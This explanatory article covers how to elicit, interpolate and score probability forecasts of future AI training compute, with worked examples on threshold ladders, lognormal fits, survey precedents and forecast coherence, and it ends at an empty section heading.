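# Eliciting Probability Distributions over Future AI Training Compute

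## Training compute and probability curves over it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers treat it as the standard measure of a training run's size, partly because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and partly because it has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. People who plan data centres, draft AI rules or forecast when AI will gain some capability therefore want to know how large the biggest runs will be in two or five years. Even a few years ahead, reasonable guesses differ by a factor of ten or more, so instead of a single number, a useful answer has to be a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible size.

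Elicitation means getting a forecaster to state their probability distribution over future training compute. One method is the threshold ladder, a series of questions about one quantity and one date. In each question, the forecaster gives the probability of passing a higher threshold, or rung, such as 10^27 operations, then 10^28, then 10^29. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on compute ladders with many rungs, so much of the evidence about how people answer them comes from forecasts of other quantities.

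### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP counts the operations in a whole training run, unlike FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps large public databases of training compute, and its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate it.

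The first starts from the model's design and its data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six run the token through the model and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

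6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second way starts from the hardware, and needs neither of those numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × running time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Peak speed also depends on the number format. A chip usually processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the estimator has to guess the format if the developer doesn't report it.

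An outsider who knows exactly how many chips trained a model can still misestimate its training compute by about a factor of two in either direction. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. Nvidia's chief executive said it was trained on a little over 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform 10^20 operations per second, so a 100-day run comes to about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Both the utilisation and the run length are assumptions. With 30% utilisation and 60 days, the total is 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP; with 50% and 150 days, it is 1.6 × 10^27.

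Epoch AI counts only the final training run in a model's training compute and leaves out the experiments that lead up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, since Epoch AI projected that the company's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who counts the whole research programme is therefore answering a different question from one who counts only the final run. The compute of the largest run so far is also easier to forecast than that of the next flagship model, because the record can't fall, while a new flagship can use less compute than the last one, as GPT-5 did.

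### Why the scale is logarithmic

Epoch AI lists models from 2010 that used between 3.5 × 10^14 and 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP to train. Astra used roughly ten billion times as much as the largest of these. On a linear axis that included Astra, every model from before about 2023 would be indistinguishable from zero. A base-10 logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten, or order of magnitude, equal space, and shows growth at a constant yearly rate as a straight line.

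A logarithmic scale also suits the errors in compute estimates. Because the hardware estimate is a product of four factors, its logarithm is a sum of four terms, and a given percentage uncertainty in any factor has the same width at every size of run. For example, not knowing whether utilisation was 30% or 50% adds 0.22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty, whether the run used 10^24 or 10^28 FLOP. The sum of many independent doubts tends towards a bell curve, which is the usual justification for drawing a normal distribution over the logarithm of compute. That justification is weak because the doubts are not all independent. A collapse in AI investment would cut both the number of chips and the budget for running them, and correlated doubts like these can produce a fatter tail than a normal distribution has.

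### Where the frontier stands

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). Fivefold growth is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

The same institute's overview of its findings lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Astra seems to have passed it. In October 2026, the New York Times published a count of the calculations behind each generation of OpenAI's GPT models. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports the first and last figures as 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion, or 10^27, for Astra. It puts the ratio at fifty million, which implies about 9 × 10^26 for Astra. The Times figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates, so the numbers for Grok 4 and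 Astra are best read as products of the same body of methods. The chip arithmetic above gives a similar result, but it relies on an assumed running time and so supports little more than the order of magnitude.

### Round numbers in law

Governments have set legal thresholds based on training compute. Developers can calculate this figure before anyone tests the model, and it is a useful but rough measure of capability, so its use is open to dispute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the extra duties for such models began in August 2025. In the US, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for "controlled models", but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26 FLOP.

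Astra's training compute is about 90 times the European threshold and nine times the Californian one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 (February 2025) as the first model above 10^26 in its data, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25 (both 90% intervals). It also examines a moving threshold that covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. In the median forecast, this threshold captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year. To set a number in advance that behaves like the moving threshold, a legislature needs to know how large the largest run will be.

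### A curve for the end of 2028

Suppose a forecaster believes that the base-10 logarithm of the compute used in the largest training run completed by the end of 2028 is normally distributed, with mean 28.5 and standard deviation 0.5. This hypothetical forecast is the example used throughout.

The example's numbers are at least plausible. Growing Astra's 9 × 10^26 fivefold a year from September 2026 gives about 10^28.6 at the end of 2028. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone moves that only between 10^28.4 and 10^28.8, so most of the width in the example has to come from the possibility that the trend breaks. It might break because part of the past growth came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaces that contribution, growth drops from fivefold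 to about 3.6-fold a year, and the estimate for the end of 2028 falls to roughly 10^28.3.

Epoch AI's dashboard projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. By the hardware formula, a training run using the whole site for nine months at 40% utilisation would take 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, just above the middle of the example distribution. Passing 10^29 in the same time and number format would require nearly three sites of that size.

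The cumulative distribution, written F(x), gives for each value x the probability that the quantity is at or below it. The exceedance probability is the rest, 1 − F(x), the chance that the quantity is above x, and this is what each rung of a ladder asks for. For the example it is

probability of exceeding 10^t = 1 − Φ((t − 28.5) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). At 10^29 the bracket equals 1. The threshold lies one standard deviation above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is 15.9%. The table does the same for five rungs, half an order of magnitude apart. Its last two columns belong to the scoring rule below.

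| Threshold (FLOP) | Probability above | Probability at or below | Outcome if the largest run is 10^28.2 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 10^28 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1 | 0.025 |
| 10^28.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10^29 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 10^29.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0 | 0.0005 |

The smooth curve doesn't reflect everything the forecaster knows. It gives a chance of about one in a thousand that the record at the end of 2028 will be below 9 × 10^26, a level that Astra has apparently reached already. This is harmless for most purposes, but it shows that a smooth formula can contradict known facts in its tails.

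A quantile reads the cumulative distribution in the other direction: it starts from a share of the probability and gives the value below which that share lies. The 50% quantile is the median. Epoch AI used this form when, in March 2025, it asked 13 of its staff for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of investment in the largest training run of 2028. In the compute example, the 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithm, at 10^29.32, or about 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP. The others follow in the same way:

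| Quantile | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| 25% | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| 50% | 3.2 × 10^28 |
| 75% | 6.9 × 10^28 |
| 95% | 2.1 × 10^29 |

The 95% quantile is 6.6 times the median, and the median is 6.6 times the 5% quantile, so the two gaps are equal as ratios, but the upper gap is far wider in FLOP. The average of the logarithm is 28.5, which corresponds to a median of 10^28.5 FLOP. The average of compute itself is nearly twice as high, at about 6.1 × 10^28 FLOP, because the few enormous outcomes pull it up. The question "What do you expect the largest run to be?" is therefore ambiguous, since both the median and the average are defensible answers.

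### Scoring the ladder

Once 2028 is over, and supposing that everyone can agree how large the largest run was (developers often disclose too little to settle it), someone can grade the forecast. The ranked probability score takes each rung in turn, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, and adds up the squares. The outcome is 1 if the quantity passed the rung and 0 if it did not:

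score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)².

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If the largest run is 10^28.2 FLOP, it passes the first two rungs but not the other three, and the example forecast scores about 0.30. Most of that comes from the rung at 10^28.5, where a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whatever the outcome. A forecaster who answered 50% on all five rungs would score 1.25.

The score depends on how far the forecast is from the outcome. The same forecast would score 0.98 if the outcome were 10^29.2 and 1.94 if it were 10^29.7, because each further threshold on the wrong side adds its own penalty. The score also penalises false confidence. A second forecaster with the same centre but half the spread (a standard deviation of 0.25) would do slightly better at 10^28.2 (0.25 against 0.30) and clearly worse at 10^29.2 (1.21 against 0.98).

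Shading one's answers doesn't pay, at least on average. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of passing some rung is p but reports q. The expected penalty there is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. The second term is the price of being uncertain at all, and no choice of q can reduce it. Since this holds at every rung, it holds for the sum.

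The score ignores where the outcome falls between two rungs, so 10^28.05 and 10^28.45 would both give the example 0.30. It also depends on the choice of rungs. Extra rungs can only add to the total, so a score of 0.30 on five rungs and one of 0.50 on twelve don't show which forecaster did better. Some authors divide by the number of rungs, which would turn the 0.30 into 0.06. This removes the effect of the ladder's length, but scores will still be misleadingly good if most of the rungs are far out in the tails, where almost any sensible answer is nearly right.

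## How a ladder of thresholds recovers a distribution

The ranked probability score uses only the answers at the rungs, but most people who want a forecast need the whole curve. A data-centre planner might want the 10% quantile as a cautious estimate of the largest run, and that value will nearly always fall between two rungs. Turning a few answers into a curve requires at least one assumption, which can affect the tails more than the answers do.

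### Building the ladder

The designer first fixes the quantity and the date. The running example uses the compute of the largest training run completed by the end of 2028. Every question on the ladder must use this definition, because answers about different quantities don't describe a single distribution.

The lowest and highest rungs should sit where the forecaster is almost sure of the answer, because the ladder gives no information about the shape of the distribution beyond them. Astra used about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so 10^27 is a sensible bottom rung. A sensible top rung is 10^30, because passing it by the end of 2028 would take growth of about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold recently, and few forecasters would give that much of a chance.

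The designer then spaces the rungs evenly in logarithms, so each is the same multiple of the one below. Four rungs from 10^27 to 10^30 are an order of magnitude apart, and seven are half an order apart. Even spacing in FLOP would waste nearly all of the questions, because with ten equal steps from 10^27 to 10^30, the second rung would already be at about 10^29, above 84% of the example distribution.

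With whole-order rungs, the forecaster in the example answers 99.9%, 84.1%, 15.9% and 0.1%. Subtracting each answer from the one before gives the probability of the range between the two rungs: 15.8% for 10^27 to 10^28, 68.2% for 10^28 to 10^29, and 15.8% for 10^29 to 10^30. The remaining 0.2% is split equally between the ranges below 10^27 and above 10^30. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, give the general formula for weather warnings, where N thresholds produce N + 1 categories. They put a value that falls exactly on a threshold in the category below it, which fits a question about the chance of being "above" the rung. If a forecaster gives a higher rung a higher probability than the rung below it, the subtraction produces a negative probability, and someone has to correct the answers before drawing a curve.

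### Filling the gaps between rungs

The simplest curve joins the known points of the cumulative distribution with straight lines, which amounts to spreading each range's probability evenly across it. If q lies between the cumulative probabilities F(a) and F(b) at two neighbouring rungs, 10^a and 10^b, the q quantile is at 10^t, where

t = a + (b − a) × (q − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

For the 10% quantile in the example, the neighbouring rungs are 10^27 and 10^28, with cumulative probabilities of 0.1% and 15.9%. The formula gives t = 27.63, or 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP, while the true value is 7.2 × 10^27. The estimate is too low because most of the probability between the two rungs lies close to 10^28, and the straight line spreads it evenly on the log scale. For the corresponding reason, the estimate of the 90% quantile is too high, at 2.4 × 10^29 instead of 1.4 × 10^29. The median is exactly right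 only because the distribution is symmetric and its centre happens to fall midway between two rungs.

The lines have to be straight on the logarithmic scale. A straight line between 10^28 and 10^29 on a linear FLOP scale would put the median at 5.5 × 10^28, which is 74% too high.

The main alternative is to assume a family of curves and find the member that best fits the answers. For compute the natural choice is the lognormal, which means a normal distribution over the logarithm. The analyst looks for the mean m and standard deviation s that minimise

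(F₁ − Φ((t₁ − m)/s))² + … + (Fₙ − Φ((tₙ − m)/s))²,

where Fₖ is the stated probability of being at or below rung k, and tₖ is the rung's exponent. Two unknowns need only two informative answers. In the example, the 84.1% at 10^28 puts that rung one standard deviation below the mean, and the 15.9% at 10^29 puts that one a standard deviation above it. So m is 28.5, s is 0.5, and the 10% quantile comes out at 7.2 × 10^27, as it should.

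That success is less impressive than it looks because the example is lognormal by construction. The fit also assumes the answers are exact, but people round. If the forecaster said 80% and 20% instead of 84.1% and 15.9%, the fitted standard deviation would be 0.59 and the 10% quantile would drop to 5.5 × 10^27.

A bigger danger is that the forecaster's belief has a different shape from the fitted curve. Suppose a second forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that investment collapses and the record stalls near 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and otherwise expects about 5 × 10^28. (20% of the probability follows a normal distribution over the logarithm with mean 27.3 and standard deviation 0.15, and 80% follows one with mean 28.7 and standard deviation 0.35.) On the four whole-order rungs, this forecaster would answer 99.5%, 78.2%, 15.7% and almost zero. A lognormal with mean 28.43 and standard deviation 0.56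 matches all four answers to within half a percentage point, so the analyst could not detect the problem from the quality of the fit. But the fitted curve gives a 5% chance that the record will be below 10^27.5, while the forecaster believes the chance is 18%. Joining the answers with straight lines gives 11%, which is closer. The analyst could discover the mismatch by asking one more question, at 10^27.5.

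Splines are a compromise between the two methods. A cubic spline joins the points with pieces of cubic curve whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet, so it can bend without assuming a named family of distributions. In *Flexible Approximation of Subjective Expectations Using Probability Questions*, Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2007) tested linear, quadratic and cubic interpolation on three known distributions, using four to six evenly spaced points. Their four-point test on a normal distribution had points at one and three standard deviations either side of the mean, the same positions as the whole-order rungs in the running example. Straight lines fitted the curvature poorly, and the cubic spline gave a reasonable fit. With the running example's four answers, a cubic spline with no curvature at its ends puts the 10% quantile at 7.4 × 10^27, within 2% of the true value, compared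 with 4.2 × 10^27 for straight lines.

Bellemare and colleagues concluded that four or five points are enough for a wide variety of distributions. But all three methods fitted their two-peaked distribution poorly with that many points, and the cubic spline needed six. Splines can also produce impossible probabilities. The one fitted to the running example dips slightly below zero near 10^27.2, which would mean a negative chance of a record that low. The researchers also fitted cubic splines to real answers about how much money a partner would return in an investment game, and 12 of the 76 curves visibly fell somewhere, which a cumulative probability cannot do. A standard repair limits the slope at each problem point to between zero and three times the smaller of the two adjoining straight-line slopes.

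### What the answers leave open

Without an assumption about shape, the answers allow any curve that passes through the known points and never falls. Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, work out what this implies for common summaries. The median could be anywhere in the range that contains it, so the four whole-order answers place it between 10^28 and 10^29 and no more precisely than that. The 25% and 75% quantiles fall in the same range, so the gap between them could be anything from zero to a full order of magnitude. (In the example it is 0.67.)

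The answers put no upper limit on average compute, because they don't restrict how far the probability above the top rung extends. Moving the 0.1% above 10^30 FLOP out to 10^32 FLOP would roughly triple the average. A fitted lognormal hides this problem by extending the middle of the distribution into a region where the forecaster gave only one answer, which carries little information. Bellemare and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the end points were known. That is reasonable in a game where a partner can return at most $18, but compute has no such ceiling.

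Eyting and Schmidt also fitted several curves to one set of hypothetical answers about earnings growth. The choice of curve barely changed the mean and median but greatly changed the spread. The spread also depends on the method in the running example, where the true standard deviation is 0.5 orders of magnitude. Joining whole-order rungs with straight lines gives 0.64, if each open-ended range is treated as one order wide. Putting all of each range's probability at its midpoint, another common shortcut, gives 0.57. Eyting and Schmidt warn that the midpoint method can understate uncertainty, but here it overstates uncertainty because most of the probability in the outer ranges lies nearer the centre than their midpoints do. Comparisons of how uncertain two groups of forecasters are should therefore use the same rungs and fitting method for both.

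### How many rungs are enough

Adding rungs reduces the dependence on assumptions, but the benefit of each addition shrinks quickly. The table shows how the estimated 10% quantile in the running example changes as the spacing between rungs halves. The true value is 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The last column gives the largest gap between the straight-line curve and the true curve anywhere on the ladder.

| Spacing (orders of magnitude) | Rungs from 10^27 to 10^30 | Range that must contain the 10% quantile (FLOP) | Straight-line estimate (FLOP) | Largest error in probability |
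|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0–10 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^27 | 6.0 points |
| 1/2 | 7 | 3.2–10 × 10^27 | 6.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 points |
| 1/4 | 13 | 5.6–10 × 10^27 | 6.9 × 10^27 | 0.7 points |
| 1/8 | 25 | 5.6–7.5 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^27 | 0.2 points |

Going from four rungs to seven cuts the shortfall in the estimate from 41% to 16%. Thirteen rungs bring it to 4%, and twenty-five to under 1%. Each of these steps halves the spacing between rungs and nearly doubles the number of questions. Once the rungs are close together, halving the spacing divides the error by about four, because a smooth curve departs from a straight line between two of its points roughly in proportion to the square of the distance between them.

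Because forecasters round their answers, spacing the rungs more closely stops helping well before the last row. *Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns* (Dominitz and Manski, 2005) reports that survey respondents usually round to the nearest 5 or 10 percentage points, except near 0 and 100. Rounding to the nearest 5 can shift each answer by up to 2.5 points, about as much error as straight-line interpolation adds when the rungs are half an order of magnitude apart. For a distribution as wide as the example, quarter-order rungs are useful only if forecasters distinguish 84% from 85%.

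Straight-line interpolation also estimates each quantile from only the two neighbouring rungs. Adding just the 10^27.5 rung to the four-rung ladder moves the 10% quantile to 6.1 × 10^27, the same value the seven-rung ladder gives, while adding just the 10^28.5 rung doesn't move it. A designer who cares mainly about one tail can therefore put the extra questions there.

The right spacing also depends on how confident the forecaster is. On whole-order rungs, a forecaster whose distribution is centred on 10^28.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.15 orders of magnitude would answer 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, after rounding. Those answers show that the distribution is narrow but not how narrow. Half-order rungs add only one informative answer, 50% at 10^28.5, which locates the centre but doesn't determine the width.

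### The Survey of Economic Expectations

Economists ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when they began using ladders in surveys of the general public. *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) describes the first round of the Survey of Economic Expectations, a set of questions within a national telephone survey run from the University of Wisconsin. Interviewers reached 622 Americans between February and May 1993 and asked about household income over the next 12 months. At each rung, they asked for the "percent chance" that income before taxes would be less than some amount, so the answers were points on the cumulative distribution instead of exceedance probabilities.

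Expectations varied too widely for the same four thresholds to suit everyone. Among the people who gave usable answers, a tenth had a median expectation of $15,000 or less, and another tenth had one of about $80,000 or more. The interviewer therefore began by asking for the lowest and highest incomes the household could possibly have. A computer program used the midpoint of those two figures to select four consecutive thresholds from a list of 15, which ran from $5,000 to $150,000. Above $20,000, the thresholds were roughly evenly spaced on a log scale, each between 14% and 25% higher than the last.

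Dominitz and Manski used the two preliminary answers only to find the region where four questions would reveal most about the shape of the distribution, and didn't treat them as true limits. They also hoped to keep respondents from anchoring on an arbitrary first number from the interviewer. The interviewer then read out the thresholds in increasing order, pointed out any answer that was lower than an earlier one, and stopped once the respondent reached 100%.

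The method produced 437 usable sets of answers, or 70% of the sample, while only 63% of people gave full answers about the income they had already received. With a lognormal fitted to each set, every extra $1,000 of past income went with about $900 more in the median expected for the coming year. The ladders also showed how much people's uncertainty varied, which single best guesses would have missed. Among people with a median near $40,000, the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles was under $4,200 for a quarter of them and over $17,000 for another quarter. These results show that the answers were sensible, but not that they were accurate, because they were compared with past income and not with what the households went on to earn.

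For 85 of the 437 people, the best-fitting lognormal collapsed to a single point. This happens whenever at least three of the four answers are 0% or 100%, as with the confident compute forecaster above. Another 52 people, whom the researchers left out of the 437, gave the same probability at all four thresholds.

Tailoring the thresholds required preliminary questions, which 113 of the 622 people in the 1993 survey didn't answer. Only 20 more dropped out at the ladder itself. Later rounds, from July 1999 to March 2001, asked what a $1,000 investment in a diversified stock fund would be worth in a year. Dominitz and Manski's 2005 paper reports that 27% of people gave no answer on the chance that it would be worth more than $1,000. When the Michigan Survey of Consumers asked the same question in 2002–2004 without the preliminary questions, only 7% gave no answer. The surveys also differed in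 other ways, and Dominitz and Manski attribute only part of the gap to the preliminary questions. Professional forecasters would probably drop out less often because they are used to giving ranges.

The tailored thresholds also fit less closely than the procedure suggests. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) reanalysed the stock-fund answers and found that the first threshold lay outside the respondent's range for 72% of people, nearly always at or below the lowest value they had called possible. For example, someone who gave a range of $600 to $1,100 got thresholds of $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100, and only $900 and $1,000 fell strictly inside that range.

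These misplaced thresholds provided a useful check on the answers, which would have been impossible if the thresholds had fitted every respondent perfectly. A person who has just said that the fund can't fall below $600 should be almost certain that it will be worth more than $500, so an answer of 50% suggests that the number means little. On this basis, Gouret judged that at least 65% of the "50 percent" answers at the first threshold carried no information.

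Eyting and Schmidt also object that individual thresholds make people harder to compare and can influence the answers. The stock-fund version addressed part of this by including $1,000 in every set, so everyone answered one common question.

A compute ladder could use the same design, but the midpoint has to be taken in logarithms. If a forecaster gives 10^27.5 and 10^30 FLOP as the lowest and highest plausible values, the logarithmic midpoint is 10^28.75. The midpoint in FLOP is 10^29.7, and a ladder centred there would miss most of the distribution. Forecasts would stay comparable if the rungs came from a shared list, spaced half an order of magnitude apart, and everyone answered one or two of the same rungs.

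### From one date to a grid

A ladder uses several thresholds for one date. A forecaster can also keep one threshold and vary the date, giving the chance that some developer completes a run above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. These answers are points on a cumulative distribution over the date of the first such run.

Researchers who study life expectancy use this form when they ask people for their chances of living to various ages. Bissonnette and de Bresser (2018), in *Eliciting Subjective Survival Curves*, analysed such answers from a representative Dutch sample. The answers left gaps between the ages, as a ladder does between its thresholds. Even with every probability treated as exact, the answers alone left life expectancy too uncertain for useful statistical work. Interpolating between the ages, while allowing for a limited amount of rounding, narrowed the range enough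 to be informative. Rounding also explained most of the apparent inconsistencies. Only 39% of the answers, read literally, fitted a risk of death that never falls with age, but 92% did once the researchers allowed for rounding.

Everyone dies eventually, but developers may never reach a given compute threshold, so the probability of reaching it by a certain date needn't approach 100% as that date gets later. The open-ended range after the last date includes both reaching the threshold later and never reaching it.

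Asking about several thresholds at several dates produces a grid. Each cell in the grid below is the probability that the largest run completed by that date is above the threshold. The grid keeps the running example for the end of 2028 and adds two hypothetical columns. The mean of the logarithm is 27.8 and the standard deviation 0.35 for the end of 2027, and they are 29.2 and 0.65 for the end of 2029.

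| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 98.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10^28 | 28.4% | 84.1% | 96.8% |
| 10^29 | under 0.1% | 15.9% | 62.1% |
| 10^30 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |

Each column is a ladder of thresholds, and each row is a cumulative distribution over the date when a run first passes that threshold. The same probabilities can be read both ways because the record is above 10^28 at the end of 2028 if and only if some run has passed 10^28 by then. In the 10^28 row, subtracting the probability for the end of 2027 from the one for the end of 2028 gives a 55.7% chance that the first such run finishes during 2028. Straight-line interpolation puts the median date in May 2028 for 10^28 and in September 2029 for 10^29.

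Probabilities must therefore fall down each column and rise along each row, which gives an analyst a second way to catch mistakes. The row rule holds only because the question is about a record, and it would fail for the compute of the newest flagship model.

Even a complete grid doesn't show how outcomes in different years depend on each other. In the example, there is a 15.9% chance that nobody passes 10^28 by the end of 2028. If that happens, the same grid allows any probability from 0% to about 80% that someone passes 10^29 by the end of 2029, depending on whether the forecaster thinks a slow 2028 would mean a lasting slump or a short delay. The limit is about 80% because the grid gives a 3.2% chance that even 10^28 is still unpassed at the end of 2029, which is a fifth of the 15.9%. A planner who needs this conditional probability has to ask the forecaster for it separately.

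## Monotone answers and what happens as rungs are added

A ladder gives a valid curve only if its answers are monotone, meaning that the exceedance probability never rises from one rung to a higher one. This requirement comes from the meaning of the questions and holds whatever the forecaster believes about AI. Any run that uses more than 10^29 FLOP also uses more than 10^28, so every future in which the largest run passes 10^29 is also one in which it passes 10^28. If X is the compute of the largest run, then

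P(X > 10^28) = P(X > 10^29) + P(10^28 < X ≤ 10^29).

The last term is a probability and can't be negative, so the left side must be at least as large as P(X > 10^29). They are equal only if the forecaster is sure that the record won't land between the two rungs. The same proof works for any pair of thresholds. If every neighbouring pair is in order, the whole ladder is, so an analyst only has to look for neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, called reversals.

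### What a reversal can cost

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the largest run passes a given threshold. A forecaster prices the "above 10^28.5" ticket at 40 cents and the "above 10^29" ticket at 50 cents, and is willing to buy or sell at those prices. An opponent buys the first ticket from the forecaster for 40 cents and sells the forecaster the second for 50. The forecaster is now 10 cents down, and no outcome can recover the loss:

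| Largest run (FLOP) | Forecaster pays out on "above 10^28.5" | Forecaster collects on "above 10^29" | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28.5 or less | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 |
| Above 10^28.5, up to 10^29 | $1 | 0 | −$1.10 |
| Above 10^29 | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |

The argument depends on the forecaster buying and selling at the same price. A forecaster who buys at 5 cents below their stated price and sells at 5 cents above it would avoid the loss, because the opponent would pay 45 cents for the first ticket and get 45 cents for the second. So a small reversal does not harm a forecaster who treats their numbers as approximate.

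No such trap exists for a monotone ladder. If the prices never increase as the rungs go up, and all lie between $0 and $1, at least one probability distribution matches them. Under that distribution, any combination of bets at those prices has an average profit of zero, so no combination can lose money in every outcome. Monotonicity is therefore the only logical requirement for a single ladder, and absurd forecasts can meet it. For example, someone can give a 95% chance of passing 10^35 FLOP by the end of 2028, as long as every lower rung gets at least 95%.

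### Moving the deadline

A record can't fall, so the probability of passing a fixed threshold can't fall as the deadline moves later. Together with the threshold rule, this means that if one question's threshold is no higher than another's and its deadline is no earlier, its probability must be at least as high.

If both the threshold and the deadline increase, the probability can rise or fall. The hypothetical grid of four thresholds and three dates gave a 28.4% chance of passing 10^28 by the end of 2027 and a 62.1% chance of passing 10^29 by the end of 2029. These answers are compatible, even though the higher threshold has the higher probability. Of the 66 pairs of cells in that grid, 48 have a required order. Checking the 17 pairs that are adjacent in a row or column is enough to check all 48.

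The deadline rule can fail if the questions are resolved from a database that later revises its figures. Suppose each question resolves yes if the largest run listed in the database on the day of the deadline is above 10^28 FLOP. At the end of 2027, the database lists a run at 1.3 × 10^28. During 2028, the developer reveals that its chips ran at lower utilisation than outsiders had assumed, and the database's maintainers cut the estimate to 9 × 10^27. If the database lists no other run above 10^28 at the end of 2028, the 2027 question resolves yes and the 2028 question resolves no, even though the true record hasn't fallen.

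A forecaster who foresees this could coherently give the later date a lower probability. But they would have to think that, during 2028, a revision is more likely to remove a listed crossing than the database is to list its first one. Few people could defend that view when training compute is growing about fivefold a year. A question writer can avoid the problem by settling every date from a single reading of the database after the last deadline, or by counting any run the database has ever listed above the threshold.

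Revisions can also make the resolutions for a single date contradict each other, if people resolve the rungs at different times. Someone might resolve "above 10^28.75" as yes in January, using an estimate of 6 × 10^28, and resolve "above 10^28.5" as no in March, after the database estimate has dropped to 3 × 10^28. Outside estimates of compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Halving an estimate can cause this contradiction between rungs a quarter of an order of magnitude apart, which differ by a factor of 1.8, but not between rungs half an order apart, which differ by a factor of 3.2.

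### The exfiltration question

*Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated* (2023), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, has five rungs that change the year and the compute together. It concerns AI models that have been exfiltrated, or copied out of their developer's control. The table shows the rungs with the probabilities that Metaculus displayed in mid-2026 next to a related question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many*. Only two people had made forecasts.

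| Deadline | Training compute, as written | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 10e26 | Resolved no |
| Before 2028 | 10e28 | 77.5% |
| Before 2032 | 10e30 | 72.8% |
| Before 2036 | 10e32 | 87.7% |
| Before 2040 | 10e32 | 99.4% |

The drop from 77.5% to 72.8% is consistent with the deadline rule, and the rise to 87.7% is consistent with the threshold rule. The 2032 rung allows four more years than the 2028 rung but requires a hundred times the compute, so either could be more likely. Of the ten possible pairs, only the 2036 and 2040 rungs have a required order, because they share a threshold, and their probabilities are in that order. An extra rung at 10e28 for 2032 would have allowed more checks, since its probability would have to be at least as high as those of the 2028 rung and the existing 2032 rung.

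A 77.5% chance that a model above 10e28 FLOP is exfiltrated before 2028 implies at least a 77.5% chance that someone trains one by then, because a model must exist before it can be exfiltrated. The hypothetical grid gives 28.4% for a run above 10^28 by the end of 2027. In standard computer notation, 10e28 means 10 × 10^28, or 10^29, for which the grid gives less than 0.1%. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Astra's estimated 9 × 10^26 FLOP, it reaches only about 7 × 10^27 by the end of 2027. The displayed forecast is consistent within its own question, but it is very hard to reconcile with the trend in training compute.

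### Errors on a longer ladder

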